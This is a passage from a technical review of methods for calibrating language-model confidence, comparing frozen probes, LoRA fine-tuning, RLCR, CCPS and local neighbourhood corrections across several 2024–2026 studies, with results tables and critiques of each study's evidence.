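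For each of the 48 combinations, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a smoothed version of ECE to compare the overall calibration error with the error in the worse of two regions, one where δ was below −0.05 and one where it was above 0.05. In 18 combinations, the regional error was at least 0.06 higher. They report that these regions contain 41 per cent of the test data on average, but the sizes in their appendix average about 26 per cent. One of the largest gaps, for the smallest Gemma model on MMLU-Pro, is based on fewer than ten questions.

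Temperature scaling and isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing step function to the confidences, improved calibration over the test data overall. Their effects within the regions were inconsistent, and they often worsened calibration where it had been good. The local correction reduced the error in the overconfident and underconfident regions without worsening calibration elsewhere. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region was largest where δ varied most between questions.

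This comparison favours the local method, because δ both defines the regions and supplies the correction. Like the LoCal Nets experiments, these experiments also lack a control in which an ordinary classifier is trained on the same features and labels. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did test a network that predicts the residual directly, but only on artificial data.

They have better evidence that the regions are real. For six combinations, they shuffled the training and validation labels 20 times and repeated the whole procedure. In three, the shuffled labels produced essentially no gap in the test data. But for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, the gap was 0.063 with shuffled labels and 0.135 with real ones, so this kind of search can find a sizeable gap by chance. The newly learned features revealed a region with above-average error in 80 per cent of the 48 combinations, compared with 58 per cent for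 a kernel on the original features.

### Frozen probes and low-rank fine-tuning

A probe can use only what the frozen features already contain, while fine-tuning lets the features change to make correctness easier to predict. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on six models from the LLaMA-2 and Mistral families. They fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only the two thin matrices B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, their rank of 8 means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

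They trained on about 20,000 graded answers from 16 datasets and tested on MMLU, with and without the answer options. The probe beat the untrained baselines on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, good performance required both LoRA and a prompt asking whether the answer was correct. About 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000. The fine-tuning also needed a penalty on changes to the model's original predictions. The penalty reduced ECE from 29.9 to 10.8 per cent and hardly changed AUROC.

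Two further experiments suggest why the probe fell short. Classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings from other models did about as well as the probe. Kapoor and colleagues also trained a LoRA model on data in which they had replaced the real answers with wrong ones but kept the original grades. This model could learn only which questions tend to be hard, and it also did about as well as the probe. Fine-tuning on the real answers did much better, presumably because the model learned to judge the answer as well as the question.

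The fine-tuned model only estimated confidence, and the original model still wrote the answers, so fine-tuning could not lower answer accuracy. However, using both models required switching between two sets of weights.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared three approaches using Qwen2.5-7B. They first trained the model by reinforcement learning to answer correctly, then predicted its correctness either with a linear probe on its final layer or with a second, fully fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-7B. The third approach, RLCR, trains a single model to write an answer and state a confidence q, with the reward

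y − (q − y)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is p². The model therefore earns the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and reporting that probability as its confidence.

The table shows results on the training task and averages over other tasks. The training task is either mathematics or HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages. The two classifiers differ only in their loss.

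| Trained on | Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks (%) | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Linear probe | 63.0 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 53.9 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| | Classifier, NLL | 63.0 | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| | Classifier, Brier | 63.0 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 53.9 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
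| Mathematics | Linear probe | 72.9 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 52.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| | Classifier, NLL | 72.9 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| | Classifier, Brier | 72.9 | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5 | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

On the training tasks, the fine-tuned classifiers beat the probe clearly on AUROC and slightly on ECE. RLCR did best after training on HotpotQA, but much of its lead came from writing out an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues told the model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 on HotpotQA and from 0.21 to 0.26 on other tasks, close to the NLL classifier's figures.

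A frozen model can also be better calibrated than a fine-tuned one. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CCPS, which pushes a frozen model's features in the direction that most quickly makes the chosen token less likely. A small classifier then predicts whether the answer is correct from how much the output changes. On four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, CCPS had a lower ECE than a LoRA method from Kapoor's group in all twelve comparisons. On multiple-choice MMLU, its ECE was about 6 per cent for every model, against 8 to 45 per cent for LoRA. On open-ended questions, LoRA had the higher AUROC for the two smaller models.

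The LoRA baseline was probably weak, though. Its AUROC on multiple-choice MMLU was 0.52 for the largest model, barely better than guessing, which suggests the training failed. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of steps for all models. The 5-percentage-point gain in accuracy they report for CCPS is in telling right answers from wrong ones, since CCPS does not change the answers.

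Fine-tuning a model that also writes the answers can change those answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes them. On long answers, adding LoRA raised AUROC from 0.854 to 0.894 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 0.867 to 0.905 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Without a penalty on changes to the output, LoRA substantially changed what the smaller model wrote. With the penalty, the model kept its MMLU accuracy of 71.2 per cent, and AUROC was still 0.890. They did not measure calibration.

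Simple probes look better in some 2026 results than they did in the earlier comparisons. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) found that stronger regularisation alone raised a logistic-regression probe's AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957, about half the gain Obeso and colleagues got from LoRA. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on the frozen model GLM-4.7-Flash had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.287 for the model's stated confidence. The probe did not rank answers significantly better, so its advantage was mostly in calibration.

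### How far this bears on neighbourhood methods

None of these comparisons of frozen and fine-tuned features used neighbours in training. They support the general idea behind reshaping features, since changing the features often improved AUROC, which rescaling cannot do. But the gains came from ordinary training on correctness labels, so they don't show that matching local frequencies would add anything. Only Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested learned neighbourhoods on language models of this size. On Amazon reviews, NeSCal kept the text encoder frozen and brought only small gains.

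The image results may not carry over either. Most neighbourhood methods were developed on networks such as ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters and is trained repeatedly on the same labelled images. A frozen language model is not trained on the correctness labels, so its features should not separate right from wrong answers more cleanly on the graded examples than on new ones. Having only two labels also helps, because a neighbourhood needs far fewer examples than with a hundred classes.

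Training a new network on the graded answers can make neighbourhoods overly clean again. KCal takes the neighbours for test questions from separate data, whereas Kobalczyk and van der Schaar take them from the data that trained their network, roughly 10,000 to 150,000 examples per benchmark. With only 600 training examples per subject area, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that networks with one or two hidden layers had much higher calibration error than linear probes. But *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found no difference between linear and two-layer probes. A projection that learns neighbourhoods is at least as flexible as these small networks, so it would probably need a large set of graded answers.

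### New subjects and question formats

Gains from fine-tuning can carry over to new subjects. Kapoor and colleagues' training data contained almost no social science, yet their LoRA model did about as well there as in other subjects. On programming problems, LoRA fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.57 to 0.80 for LLaMA-2 7B and from 0.66 to 0.85 for Mistral 7B. ECE fell from 70 to 21 per cent for Mistral but rose from 41 to 46 per cent for LLaMA-2, which solved only 3 per cent of the problems. A confidence estimate can therefore rank answers well on a new task even when its values are far too high. Damani and colleagues found that both ranking and calibration got worse on other tasks, where the probe trained on mathematics had a lower ECE than one of the two fine-tuned classifiers.

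Changes of format are harder. Kapoor and colleagues found that a probe trained on multiple-choice questions did poorly on open-ended ones, while LoRA with a prompt, also trained on multiple-choice questions, even beat a probe trained on open-ended questions. Obeso and colleagues found a similar asymmetry with linear probes. Probes trained on short answers trailed by about 0.10 in AUROC on long answers, but probes trained on long answers trailed by less than 0.05 on short ones.

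Labels that are easy to collect can help with both kinds of transfer. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) first trained a LoRA model to predict how often a language model's repeated answers to a question agree, which can be measured without knowing the correct answer. They then fine-tuned it on 1,000 graded questions. On five new datasets of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.845, compared with 0.773 without the first stage and 0.858 with all 560,000 graded questions. On multiple-choice MMLU, the two-stage method did better than training on grades alone, even when both used all the graded questions. A linear layer on frozen features did worse than LoRA.

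Local corrections have not been tested this way. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar split each benchmark at random, so nearly every test question shared its subject and format with some training questions. If a new kind of question had no close neighbours, the kernel would still return a weighted average of residuals from unrelated questions, and the correction could move the confidence in the wrong direction.
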